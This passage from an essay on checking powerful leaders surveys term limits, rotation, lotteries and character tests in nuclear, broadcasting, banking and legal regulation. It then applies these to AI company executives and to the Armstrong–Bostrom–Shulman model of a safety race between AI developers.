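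A company can reduce the loss of expertise by limiting how long someone holds authority instead of how long she works there. For example, a scientist could give up the final decision on releases after four years but continue to direct research. But her successor may find it hard to overrule her, and a founder with a majority of the votes keeps control whatever her title.

### Rotation and selection by lot

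Rotation moves people between posts before they build relationships they can exploit. American law, for instance, requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change after five years. The economist Klaus Abbink (2004) found in a laboratory bribery game that officials took smaller bribes when they kept meeting new partners. An AI company could rotate the people who approve its models so that no approver spends years becoming friends with the same research team.

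People who have just rotated into a job know less about it, however, and may have to rely on the staff they are supposed to check. If only three people in a company understand its most dangerous system, rotating the job among them gives outsiders little protection. Officials can also manipulate rotation if they influence where they go next. In Hanna and Wang's study, nurses who had been at their clinic longer reported lower dice totals, possibly because corrupt officials are better at getting themselves moved to attractive posts. A fixed schedule would be safer than letting people apply for their next position.

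Unlike these measures, selection by lot changes who wants the job, because an ambitious person gains nothing by campaigning for a post that is filled at random. The ancient Athenians chose most of their officials by lot, usually for one year, but elected their generals. Aristotle wrote that democracies fill all offices by lot, or all those that need no experience or skill. That exception is a serious problem for laboratories, because choosing at random from the public would put someone in charge who could not tell a good safety test from a bad one. Choosing at random among fifty qualified people might do little harm.

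Choosing leaders by lottery may keep out people who crave office, but those chosen still face the temptations of power. The leaders in Bendahan's study were given their power by chance, and most of those with the greatest power still took money from their followers.

Random selection is easier to use for the people who choose or oversee a leader than for the leader. From 1268, Venice appointed its doge, the head of state, through alternating rounds of lottery and election. The lotteries made it hard for any family to know whom to bribe, while the final electors could still choose an able man. A technology company could draw an appointments panel at random from a large pool of qualified outsiders and let the panel choose the chief executive. In a small field, many people in the pool would know the candidates or have worked for them, so the company might have to include people with less technical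 knowledge.

### Advisers who can speak freely

A leader may also get worse because people stop telling her that she is wrong. Machiavelli advised princes to let a few wise men tell them the truth, but only about matters the prince asked about. A prince who follows this advice can easily avoid bad news by not asking for it.

An adviser who depends on the leader's favour is not very secure either. Emperor Taizong of Tang China prized his minister Wei Zheng for contradicting him, and when Wei died in 643, Taizong compared him to a mirror. According to Chinese histories, Taizong later became suspicious of Wei and had his memorial stone knocked down.

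An adviser to a technology leader should therefore have a fixed contract that the leader cannot end, the right to choose which subjects to raise, and direct access to the board. The company would lose less talent this way than under a term limit, because the leader can stay. But anyone able to find a serious flaw in an advanced AI model is probably someone the company wants to build the next one. Outside advisers also need to see confidential work, and each one increases the chance of a leak. The leader can still ignore their advice, so the board needs to hear it too.

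## Character tests in nuclear, broadcasting, banking and legal regulation

In several industries, the law already makes good character a condition of holding a licence or a post. Regulators have had to judge character with little evidence and detect people who are skilled at faking it, and some have used the test against people they disliked. The table compares the main regimes.

| Regime | Who decides | Where people can appeal | How often the answer is no |
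|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearances | The agency responsible for the secrets | Mostly inside the government | A small minority, varying by agency |
| US nuclear plant licences | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal appeals court | Almost never on character |
| US nuclear weapons duty | Military commanders or the Energy Department | Inside the same department | About 2.5 to 5 percent lost certification each year late in the Cold War |
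| US broadcasting licences | Federal Communications Commission | Federal appeals court | Rarely |
| Senior managers of UK banks | Two financial regulators | Upper Tribunal, a specialist court | Rarely, but firms withdraw some candidates |
| Directors of large eurozone banks | European Central Bank | EU courts | Rarely, but banks withdraw some candidates |
| US lawyers | State bar examiners and courts | State supreme court | About 0.2 percent in 1982 |

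These low refusal rates are hard to interpret because the test may be useless or may discourage unsuitable people from applying. Individual cases are more informative, and the most famous one went badly wrong.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American nuclear work. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway, and the advice made Oppenheimer powerful enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the AEC in 1953. Strauss had wanted the hydrogen bomb and also resented Oppenheimer for ridiculing him at a congressional hearing.

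The Eisenhower administration had just tightened the rules for government employees. According to the American Physical Society's *June 29, 1954*, they now had to be loyal and also have a background "clearly consistent with the interests of national security". William Borden, until recently the senior aide on Congress's atomic energy committee, had concluded that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and in November 1953 he wrote to the director of the FBI about him. Campbell (1954), a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), described the letter in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* as making very grave accusations about Oppenheimer's character, loyalty and associations. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December.

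A three-man board chaired by Gordon Gray, a university president, heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Oppenheimer had four lawyers, who could cross-examine witnesses. But the board members had spent days reading FBI files that his lawyers were not allowed to see. The FBI was also tapping his telephone and telling Strauss what Oppenheimer and his lawyers were planning.

The newspaper report *Dr. Oppenheimer Suspended* said that June that all three board members found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets. But Gray and Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, recommended denying him access to secrets. They cited a serious disregard for security requirements, "susceptibility to influence" and "disturbing" conduct over the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Atom* quotes their concern that he had gone beyond his role as a scientific adviser by using his influence on questions that were not purely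 technical. The third member, the chemist Ward Evans, replied that Oppenheimer had not hindered the bomb's development.

On 29 June 1954 the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to deny J. Robert Oppenheimer access to restricted data. In its majority opinion, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) dropped the complaint about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and accepted that he had been entitled to his opinion. It based its decision on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which required it to consider "the character, associations, and loyalty" of people doing its work. The majority found "fundamental defects" in his character and associations with Communists that went far beyond what was prudent.

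### Candour and associations

All six examples that the majority listed under the heading of character concerned candour. The most serious dated from 1943, when Oppenheimer told Colonel Pash, a military intelligence officer, about a Soviet attempt to obtain information on the bomb. He had waited eight months to report the approach, and he refused for almost four more to name the intermediary, his friend Haakon Chevalier. In 1954 he admitted under oath that the detailed story he had told Pash was a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". The majority pointed out that he had lied either to Pash or to the board.

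The other examples were weaker. Three involved contradictory statements about which of his acquaintances Oppenheimer had known to be Communists. In another, his letter to a newspaper appeared to contradict his congressional testimony about a colleague. In the last, he had called his committee "surprisingly unanimous" in the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb, although an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to him beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

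The majority made separate findings about Oppenheimer's associations. He had given money regularly to the Communist Party until at least 1942 and had mixed with its officials. The majority said these early ties were not "a controlling reason" for its decision but mattered because he had kept some of them up. Chevalier had stayed at his home in 1950, and the two had met twice in Paris in December 1953.

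Smyth (1954), a physicist and the only commissioner to vote for Oppenheimer, answered these charges one by one. He called the lie to Pash inexcusable, but noted that Oppenheimer had lied to protect a friend, had flatly refused the Soviet request and reported it without being asked, and had done nothing similar in the eleven years since. Some of the contradictions, he wrote, depended on a garbled transcript. He could not see why anyone trying to suppress Seaborg's letter would leave it in the files he handed over. Oppenheimer's continuing associations consisted of a few social visits and chance meetings, such as running into two former students on his way back from the barber.

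Smyth and the majority disagreed more deeply about the purpose of the test. Smyth thought character and associations mattered only if they made Oppenheimer more likely to reveal secrets. The government had watched Oppenheimer for most of eleven years, listening to his calls and reading his mail, and had found no sign that he had ever revealed any. The majority thought someone with so much access owed the country exemplary reliability and self-discipline in general.

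The majority had a reasonable case against Oppenheimer on candour, which is a role virtue. A false story about espionage may lead an investigator to spend months chasing the wrong people, even if the person who told it is loyal. If Oppenheimer had told the lie in 1953 instead of 1943, removing him might well have been right. The findings about his associations had much less to do with his job, especially since the government already knew about nearly all of them and had kept employing him.

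But the case also shows how easily a test of candour can become a pretext. A truthful person who answered 500 factual questions over a decade and misremembered 1 percent of the answers would leave five contradictions for an opponent with the transcripts to present. Smyth said that few men could survive such a long investigation without many of their actions being misinterpreted. The AEC did not put its other advisers through a similar investigation, so nobody knows how they would have compared.

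The loyalty test was even easier to stretch. Thomas Murray voted with the majority but wrote, in a separate opinion published by the Atomic Energy Commission, that it had missed the main issue. He defined loyalty in light of "the present crisis" and concluded that Oppenheimer was disloyal, although the Gray board had unanimously found that he was not.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could also have let Oppenheimer's consulting contract lapse on 30 June, the day after the decision, as another AEC opinion acknowledged. That would have ended his work for the AEC without publicly labelling him a security risk.

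The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's records, published the complete transcript of the hearing in 2014. Scholars quoted in East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* thought the previously secret testimony tended to exonerate him. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and that the process had been biased and unfair, but she did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance.

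### The character of a power company

Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, ask for any information it needs about "the character of the applicant". The applicant is usually a company, so the NRC has had to decide what it means for a company to have a character.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's leading character case concerned the South Texas Project, a pair of reactors that Houston Lighting and Power was building. In 1980 federal investigators reported that construction staff had harassed and intimidated quality inspectors. The commission's *Partial Initial Decision* describes the resulting order for a hearing on whether the utility had the "managerial competence and corporate character" to receive a licence. The commissioners said they could refuse a licence for "abdication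 of responsibility" or "abdication of knowledge". The second phrase is useful for technology companies because it covers executives who avoid lying by keeping themselves uninformed.

After long hearings, a licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no basis for concluding that the utility currently lacked the competence or character for a licence. Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power, a local group, appealed and objected in its brief that the board had treated only deliberate and known falsehoods as evidence of bad character. The group had a point, since candour requires more than not lying. The utility had already replaced the contractor that designed and built the plant, and the reactors received their licences in the late 1980s.

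The owners of Three Mile Island had a worse record. One of the plant's two reactors partly melted in March 1979, and the NRC kept the undamaged one shut while it examined the management. During the proceedings, it emerged that operators had cheated on their licensing examinations in 1981. Staff had also falsified leak measurements at the damaged reactor before the accident, and the operating company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over the falsification in 1984. The commissioners still voted 4 to 1 in May 1985 to allow the restart. By then a new company with largely new managers was running the plant, and the NRC required its own approval before anyone who had operated the damaged reactor could hold a responsible post at the other.

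A company, unlike a person, can change its character by replacing its people. This makes a character test more forgiving for companies and gives them a reason to dismiss wrongdoers, but it also lets an owner dismiss a few managers and keep whatever incentives produced the misconduct. The test is weaker still when failing the company would mean abandoning a plant that cost billions. Later NRC rulings have narrowed the inquiry further by requiring a direct and obvious relationship between the alleged character defect and the licence in question.

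### Staff who handle nuclear weapons

The American government tests people who handle nuclear weapons much more often than it tests the executives of power companies. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program combines a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment, a security review, and random drug and alcohol tests. Staff must requalify every year. A concerned supervisor can immediately take someone off sensitive work without proof of a problem, and the employee can then contest a permanent removal.

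The armed forces have a similar programme. The physician Herbert Abrams, who studied it at the end of the Cold War, found that it removed thousands of people in some years, often for drug or alcohol abuse. The programme mostly assesses reliability, which overlaps with character but also covers illness and stress. Removing someone temporarily for illness or stress carries less stigma than a finding of bad character, so supervisors have less reason to hesitate.

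Even frequent screening did not prevent cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. In 2014 the Air Force found that about 90 officers responsible for launching nuclear missiles had shared answers to proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not reported it. Investigators blamed commanders who treated perfect scores as necessary for promotion. The officers had all passed the reliability programme, which was designed to identify unreliable individuals, not cheating throughout a unit. The Air Force dismissed nine commanders and stopped grading the monthly tests by score.

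### Fifteen years of RKO

American broadcasting law has the longest record of arguments about character. The Communications Act lists character among the qualifications of a licensee. Brown, in *Character and Candor Requirements for FCC Licensees*, thought that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could hardly have ignored bad character even if the Act had not mentioned it. For decades the FCC had no written policy on what counted, and its decisions were inconsistent.

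RKO General, a subsidiary of General Tire and Rubber, owned television stations in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. In 1965 a competitor opposed the renewal of its Los Angeles licence, alleging that companies had to advertise on RKO's stations to do business with General Tire. Ten years later, rivals for the Boston licence accused General Tire of bribing officials and keeping secret accounts. RKO told the FCC that the charges were groundless, while the Securities and Exchange Commission was already investigating General Tire. General Tire admitted a long list of misconduct in 1977. In 1980 the FCC ruled that RKO was unfit to hold any of the three licences.

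In the appeal, *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Mikva (1981) rejected most of the FCC's reasons for disqualifying RKO. The FCC could not disqualify RKO for trade practices from the early 1960s that had become clearly improper only later. It also could not find, without a hearing, that RKO had deliberately filed false accounts. General Tire's misconduct abroad counted against RKO but was not enough on its own. The court upheld the loss of the Boston licence solely because RKO had not been candid with the FCC, and it sent the other two cases back to the FCC.

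RKO objected that it had not misled anyone. Mikva answered by quoting a 1946 Supreme Court ruling: "The fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed." He also thought it unnecessary to establish which officials at RKO or General Tire had withheld the information, because the licensee was responsible for the information the regulator received. This rule is sensible for any company whose executives might otherwise blame each other, but it does not identify which of them should lose their jobs.

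In 1982, Congress passed a law that let RKO keep its New York station by moving it to New Jersey. In 1987, according to Time's *Turning Off RKO's Licenses*, an FCC judge denied renewal of the company's Los Angeles license and stripped it of twelve radio stations and another television station. RKO then sold its stations in a series of settlements. Disney bought the Los Angeles station for more than $300 million, and about a third of the money went to the rival that had first complained in 1965. The case lasted more than two decades, and in that time either an unfit company kept broadcasting or a fit one was needlessly under suspicion.

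### Murder, fraud and ethics felonies

In 1986 the FCC narrowed its character test to focus mainly on violations of its own rules and a few kinds of outside misconduct that bore on truthfulness or fair competition, such as fraud against another government agency. With rare exceptions, it considered outside misconduct only after a court or another agency had found it proved. The narrower test was more predictable, but it soon looked too lenient. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the policy ignored even murder if it was unrelated to broadcasting, and that the FCC's new chairman, Alfred Sikes, had told Congress there was no shortage of law-abiding people who wanted to run stations. That year the FCC decided that any felony conviction would be relevant, though not automatically disqualifying.

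The wider test came before the courts after Michael Rice, who owned five radio stations in Missouri and Indiana, was convicted in 1994 of sexually abusing five children. His companies argued that these crimes had nothing to do with radio. In *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Garland (2000) upheld the loss of their licences, reasoning that the FCC relies heavily on its licensees to police themselves, so a willingness to break the law is relevant. The companies had also told the FCC that Rice no longer had any part in running the stations, when he was heavily involved. Their lawyers conceded that this deception alone would have justified revocation.

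A test based only on candour would therefore have reached the same result, without requiring anyone to decide whether a child abuser is also likely to lie to a regulator. Garland thought that inference was reasonable and that the case confirmed it. Past misconduct predicts future misconduct to some extent, but usually much less reliably than one striking case suggests.

The FCC weighs eight mitigating factors, including how serious, frequent and recent the misconduct was and whether the person has been rehabilitated. The procedure protects licensees fairly well. According to the Broadcast Law Blog, an administrative law judge considers the evidence, which has usually been submitted in writing since 2020, and the full commission can review the decision. Wiley Rein's *ALJ Declines To Rubber Stamp EB Position On License Revocation* (2023) describes two cases that station owners won. Michael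 Hubbard, a former speaker of the Alabama House of Representatives, had six felony convictions under the state's ethics law. Joseph Armstrong, who owned a station in Tennessee, had made a false statement on a tax return. Judge Jane Hinckley Halprin ruled that the FCC's enforcement staff had not met their burden of proof against either man.

Armstrong's crime was lying to a government agency, which even the 1986 policy counted. But it was a single offence, he had completed his sentence, and he had found a new tax preparer. Hubbard's case is harder because he had abused a public office. The judge accepted that this could be relevant but insisted that the policy's purpose was not to pass moral judgement. Other judges might weigh the same factors differently, which is the usual drawback of deciding case by case.

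### Licences as a political weapon

People who dislike a broadcaster's programmes may also be tempted to use the character test to challenge its licence. In 2023, after Fox settled a defamation lawsuit over false claims about the 2020 election, an advocacy group challenged the renewal of Fox's station in Philadelphia on character grounds. Next TV's *Fox to FCC* reports Fox's reply that the challenge would bring the FCC into conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The group answered that the issue was misconduct, because senior managers had knowingly broadcast false news. Both descriptions were plausible, and applying a character test to such a case requires the regulator to judge news coverage.

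In January 2025, FCC Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel rejected four filings against television stations, including the challenge to Fox, saying they all sought to "weaponize" the FCC's licensing authority (Benton Institute, *FCC Chairwoman Rosenworcel Acts to Preserve First Amendment*, 2025). Within days her successor, Brendan Carr, revived the other three, against ABC, CBS and NBC stations, but not the one against Fox.

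In April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal within a month, although none of the licences expired before 2028 (TV Tech, *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses*, 2026). It said it was investigating possible employment discrimination. President Trump had repeatedly demanded that ABC lose its licences over its news coverage and late-night comedy. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily halted the review, finding that ABC was likely to prove retaliation (CBS News, *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses after network alleged retaliation*). The FCC denies retaliating and expects to win the case.

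The FCC did not formally call this a character review, but a character test would give officials the same power over a company they disliked. ABC had not lost any licences, but the judge thought the proceedings alone were enough to deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking freely. An AI company facing an open-ended review of its chief executive's character might similarly avoid criticising the government, or agree to a request from officials that it ought to refuse.

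### Bankers who answer by name

British regulators rewrote their rules for bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming not to know what was happening below them. The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, gives each top manager a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators can punish managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent problems in their areas, so the regime addresses what the NRC called abdication of knowledge.

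The regime also includes a fit-and-proper test. Before someone takes one of these posts, the bank must investigate them, obtain references covering the previous six years and apply to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority. The regulator approves the candidate only if it is satisfied about their honesty, integrity and reputation, their competence, and their financial soundness. The burden of proof therefore falls on the applicant, unlike in Halprin's two cases. The bank must also reassess its managers every year.

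The regime's best-known case concerns candour. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays since 2015, about £640,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job. The following year the FCA asked Barclays about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley approved a reply saying that the two men were not close and had last been in contact well before he joined the bank. Emails later showed that he had called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends and had stayed in touch until days before his appointment became public. The FCA fined him £1.8 million and banned him from senior posts. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million.

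The FCA had a letter and emails that contradicted it, and Staley had read both, so it did not need to decide whether a friend of Epstein's could be a good banker. Still, Staley had passed the approval process, and his attempt to unmask a whistleblower had not been enough to remove him, although it was a strong warning about how he treated oversight.

The case of Jon Frensham, a financial adviser, tested how far private conduct counts. The FCA banned him from the industry for lack of integrity after he was convicted of attempting to meet a child following sexual grooming. In 2021 the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban but criticised the FCA for not explaining well enough how the offence bore on his work. The tribunal gave considerable weight to his failure to tell the regulator about his arrest and other matters. Like Rice's radio companies, Frensham would have had a stronger case if he had been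 open with his regulator.

Britain is now easing the regime in some ways and extending it in others. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to halve its administrative burden, partly by approving candidates faster and requiring approval for fewer posts. Since September 2026, serious bullying and harassment of colleagues has counted as a breach of the conduct rules across most of the financial industry, as it already could in banks. Such misconduct is only loosely a private matter, because employees who fear their boss are unlikely to report problems.

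The European Central Bank assesses whether directors of the eurozone's largest banks have good repute, experience, independence of mind and enough time to do the job. It may consider pending criminal cases, which the FCC generally would not. Some countries used to let directors start before the assessment. Under EU rules that took effect in January 2026, large banks normally must apply at least 30 working days before a director starts, which makes the assessment closer to a prior check.

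It is difficult to tell how much these tests have improved banking. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the British regime in 2020, about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and higher capital requirements and new management after the crisis could also explain some of the improvement.

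### Fishing licences and bombs

Would-be lawyers in the United States must prove their good moral character before they can practise. State bar examiners question applicants about crimes, debts, lawsuits, employment and sometimes their mental health. The legal scholar Deborah Rhode surveyed examiners across the country for her classic 1985 study, *Moral Character as a Professional Credential*, and found that they had refused only about 0.2 percent of applicants in 1982. Many more had endured intrusive questions or long delays, and nobody knows how many people were deterred from applying.

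The few refusals were inconsistent. Rhode describes a local committee in Michigan that declined to certify someone who had broken fishing licence rules ten years earlier. At about the same time, other examiners in the state admitted people convicted of child molestation and of conspiring to bomb a public building. Examiners also disagreed about how to treat drug offences, bankruptcy and unmarried couples who lived together. The profession was often more lenient with practising lawyers who had harmed clients than with applicants, whose conduct as students was much weaker evidence of how they would treat clients.

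In 1957 the Supreme Court warned that a standard as vague as good moral character could easily become an instrument of discrimination. California had refused to admit Raphael Konigsberg to the bar, and he would not answer questions about Communist Party membership. In a companion case from New Mexico, the court ruled that any qualification must have a rational connection with a person's fitness to practise law. Neither ruling defined good character, and in 1961 the court let California exclude Konigsberg for refusing to answer.

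Later evidence also counts against the system. Leslie Levin, Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman compared the original applications of about 1,300 Connecticut lawyers with their later disciplinary records. Some facts in the applications, such as past debt problems, were associated with a higher risk of discipline. But discipline was so rare that even these applicants would probably never face it. The information was therefore of little use for deciding whom to admit, because it would raise many false alarms, as any search for rare wrongdoers does.

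A defender of the bar's character test could cite Stephen Glass as an easy case. Glass fabricated dozens of magazine articles in the 1990s and invented notes and websites to deceive fact-checkers. California's Supreme Court rejected his application in 2014, finding that he had still not been fully honest about the extent of his fabrications when he applied to the New York bar. The court had documents and a long pattern of deception to judge by, and honesty matters in law because courts rely on what lawyers tell them. Glass's supporters thought he had truly changed, and sixteen years after his exposure they may have been right. The bar could ask far fewer questions if it wanted only to catch cases like his.

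### Which designs worked better

The soundest decisions punished people for deceiving the regulator itself. RKO, Rice's companies and Staley had all made statements that their regulators could check against documents. They knew they owed the regulators the truth, and the offence bore directly on their fitness. The regulators did not have to decide whether they were good people, but such a test is more useful for removing leaders than for choosing them.

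Vague standards worked less well: "good moral character" let examiners in Michigan object to fishing offences, and "fundamental defects" let the AEC combine one serious lie with several doubtful memories. In the RKO case, Mikva repeated an earlier warning that the FCC should state how much each violation contributed to the penalty instead of reacting to the overall situation. Under that rule, the AEC would have had to say whether it would have removed Oppenheimer for the 1943 lie alone. Its lawyers might have found removal on that ground hard to defend, since the government had employed him for another decade after the lie.

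A test can also be too narrow. The FCC, for example, had to explain why it was disregarding murder. Requiring a clear connection with the job is a reasonable compromise. Under that rule, a conviction for violence would count against someone in charge of frightened staff, but a divorce usually would not count. An old offence should matter less each year unless the person repeats it.

An appeal to an independent court helped in nearly every regime. The judges in the RKO case threw out three of the FCC's four grounds, whereas the AEC itself made the final decision on Oppenheimer, under a chairman who had helped build the case against him. But an appeal that takes decades does little for the public or the accused. A good law would set deadlines and allow a court to stop an abusive review early, as AliKhan did with ABC's. It would also require officials to ask every holder of a post the same questions,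 so that they could not investigate only the people who had annoyed them.

Candidates for an exceptionally dangerous job should probably have to prove their fitness, as senior British bankers do, but a regulator that wants to remove someone or end their career should have to prove misconduct. In an emergency, the regulator could suspend the person first, as nuclear weapons programmes do, provided a hearing follows quickly.

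These lessons come from comparing cases rather than measuring results. No study has established that any character test prevented a nuclear accident or a bank failure, and even a perfect test would leave little evidence of the disasters it prevented.

### No such test for AI

The main AI laws contain no comparable test for the people who run AI companies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems and models. It requires companies to assess risks and keep records, but it sets no standard of honesty for their chief executives. Someone the European Central Bank considered unfit to sit on a bank's board could still lawfully run a laboratory building the most powerful AI models in Europe.

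California's frontier AI law, SB 53, comes a little closer. Passed in 2025, it forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. This duty of candour is much like the one RKO breached, losing its Boston station. But under SB 53 the company pays the fine, up to $1 million per violation, and an executive who approved the false statement can keep her job.

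A legislature could turn that duty into a character criterion with a fairly short amendment. The amendment could require companies to name the person responsible for each statement about catastrophic risk, as British banks name the manager responsible for each part of the business. If a court found that this person had knowingly misled the regulator, it could bar them from any post with authority over powerful models for a fixed number of years. The rule would not identify virtuous leaders, and it would miss dishonest ones who had not been caught. It would also depend on the regulator having enough expertise and access to company records to discover that a statement was false.

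## What well-meaning leaders can do under competition

Barring a dishonest executive from one laboratory does not slow its rivals, which is also a problem for an honest leader. If she spends an extra month on safety tests, a less careful company may use that month to overtake her, and the public could end up with the same dangerous technology controlled by a worse person.

### A model of the race

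*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is small, teams differ little in capability, so skimping on precautions is a very effective way to win.

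The model also includes how much each team dislikes losing to a rival, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (e). A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it does not mind who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams, nobody knows how capable any of them is, and all have chosen the same s. One team now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

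- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains εse/μ.
- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety while the gain exceeds the cost. They stop when the two are equal, at

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Hostility lowers safety because it makes beating a rival worth more. Extra teams lower it because each team becomes less likely to win, and therefore less likely to suffer from its own cuts, while cutting improves its chances as much as before.

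The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 0.8. With two very hostile teams, for example, s is 0.8/(1 × 2) = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

| | Very hostile (e = 1) | Half as hostile (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 60% | 20% |
| Four teams | 80% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. The AI industry is not close to doing any of these. The Hindustan Times article *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes a rivalry between Altman, Amodei and Musk that includes lawsuits, insults on social media and a refusal to link arms on stage at a summit in India.

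### Where a careful leader helps

The original model assumes that all teams think alike, but one can extend it by letting a single leader differ. Suppose one of the two very hostile teams gets a new leader who insists on complete safety. If her rival does not react, she wins only about 3 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls only from 60 percent to 58. But if he knows that she will not cut corners, he needs to cut fewer himself. His best choice is then a safety level of about 0.79, and the chance of disaster falls to about 15 percent. If one leader instead becomes half as hostile and the other knows it, the chance falls to about 43 percent.

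A leader's caution works mainly by changing what her rival does, so he has to know about it and believe it. It reduces the risk much less in a crowded race. If the leader of one of four very hostile teams insists on complete safety, the other three are still racing each other, and the risk falls only from 80 percent to about 73 percent, much as if she had left the race.

Knowing every team's capability makes the race more dangerous, although knowing that a rival is cautious makes it safer. Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by Δ, and the front-runner's safety level is s. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It will prefer to lose if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, where e measures how much it minds the other team winning. The front-runner can therefore keep her lead only if her safety level is at most Δ/e. If her lead is 0.3 and e is 1, that maximum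 is 0.3, which means at least a 70 percent risk of disaster.

The e in that formula is the rival's hostility, so a front-runner's own goodwill doesn't help if she insists on winning. If she were willing to lose, she could choose complete safety. Her rival would then overtake her by choosing a safety level just under 0.7, and the risk would be about 30 percent. Willingness to lose is therefore very valuable in this example, though probably rare among company founders.

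Nobody has measured μ or e, and the model treats the race as a single contest for one prize. Real companies release one AI system after another, and customers avoid products that misbehave, so some safety pays for itself.

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

Many people in the race justify staying in it by pointing to whoever would win if they left. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the version is that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers. The full argument needs four premises:

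1. If we stopped, someone else would build the technology about as soon.
2. They would build it less safely or use it worse.
3. Our taking part does not speed everyone up so much that it cancels the benefit.
4. We have no better way to improve the outcome, such as campaigning for a law that binds everyone.

Every contender can use this argument. Hindustan Times describes a viral post, supposedly by an engineer at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, that compared Anthropic creating superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. If someone could rank ten laboratories from best to worst, nine could truthfully say that a worse one was in the race. The second premise therefore rules out almost nobody, and the argument depends mostly on its other premises.

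The first premise is easier to defend when the race is close. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If one company held back, rivals that close would soon fill the gap. But a short lead also leaves little time for the extra care that was supposed to distinguish the better company from its rivals.

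A long lead gives companies less reason to hurry. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes the blogger Scott Alexander's view that America has about ten times China's computing power and that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. If he is right, American companies have room to be careful.

On the third premise, Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He argues that a leading company can still do good by starting a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its responsible practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi likes this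 but worries that candidates may praise a practice to please Anthropic. He also considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, getting others to copy them would not make up for a faster race. In the racing model, adding an identical fourth team to three very hostile ones raises the risk from 73 to 80 percent, so a newcomer has to be considerably better than its rivals to do any good.

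A company that relies on the argument should be able to show independent evidence of how close its rivals are, name safety practices that those rivals adopted because of the company, and describe what they did when the company held back. It should also say in advance what would make it stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to find this out in time.

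### Rotblat's departure

The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that someone worse would build it, and he left when that reason no longer applied. Miller (2005) reproduces part of a 1985 article in which Rotblat explains that he wanted the bomb only so that the Allies could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. According to *Rotblat Account*, he was shocked in March 1944 to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He asked to leave Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

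The evidence about Germany's bomb project reached Rotblat late. The biographical study *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that the Germans had given up "a long time before". He had already doubted that they could build a bomb, but kept working in case they found a shortcut. When rivals work in secret, people can spend years competing with a project that has already been abandoned.

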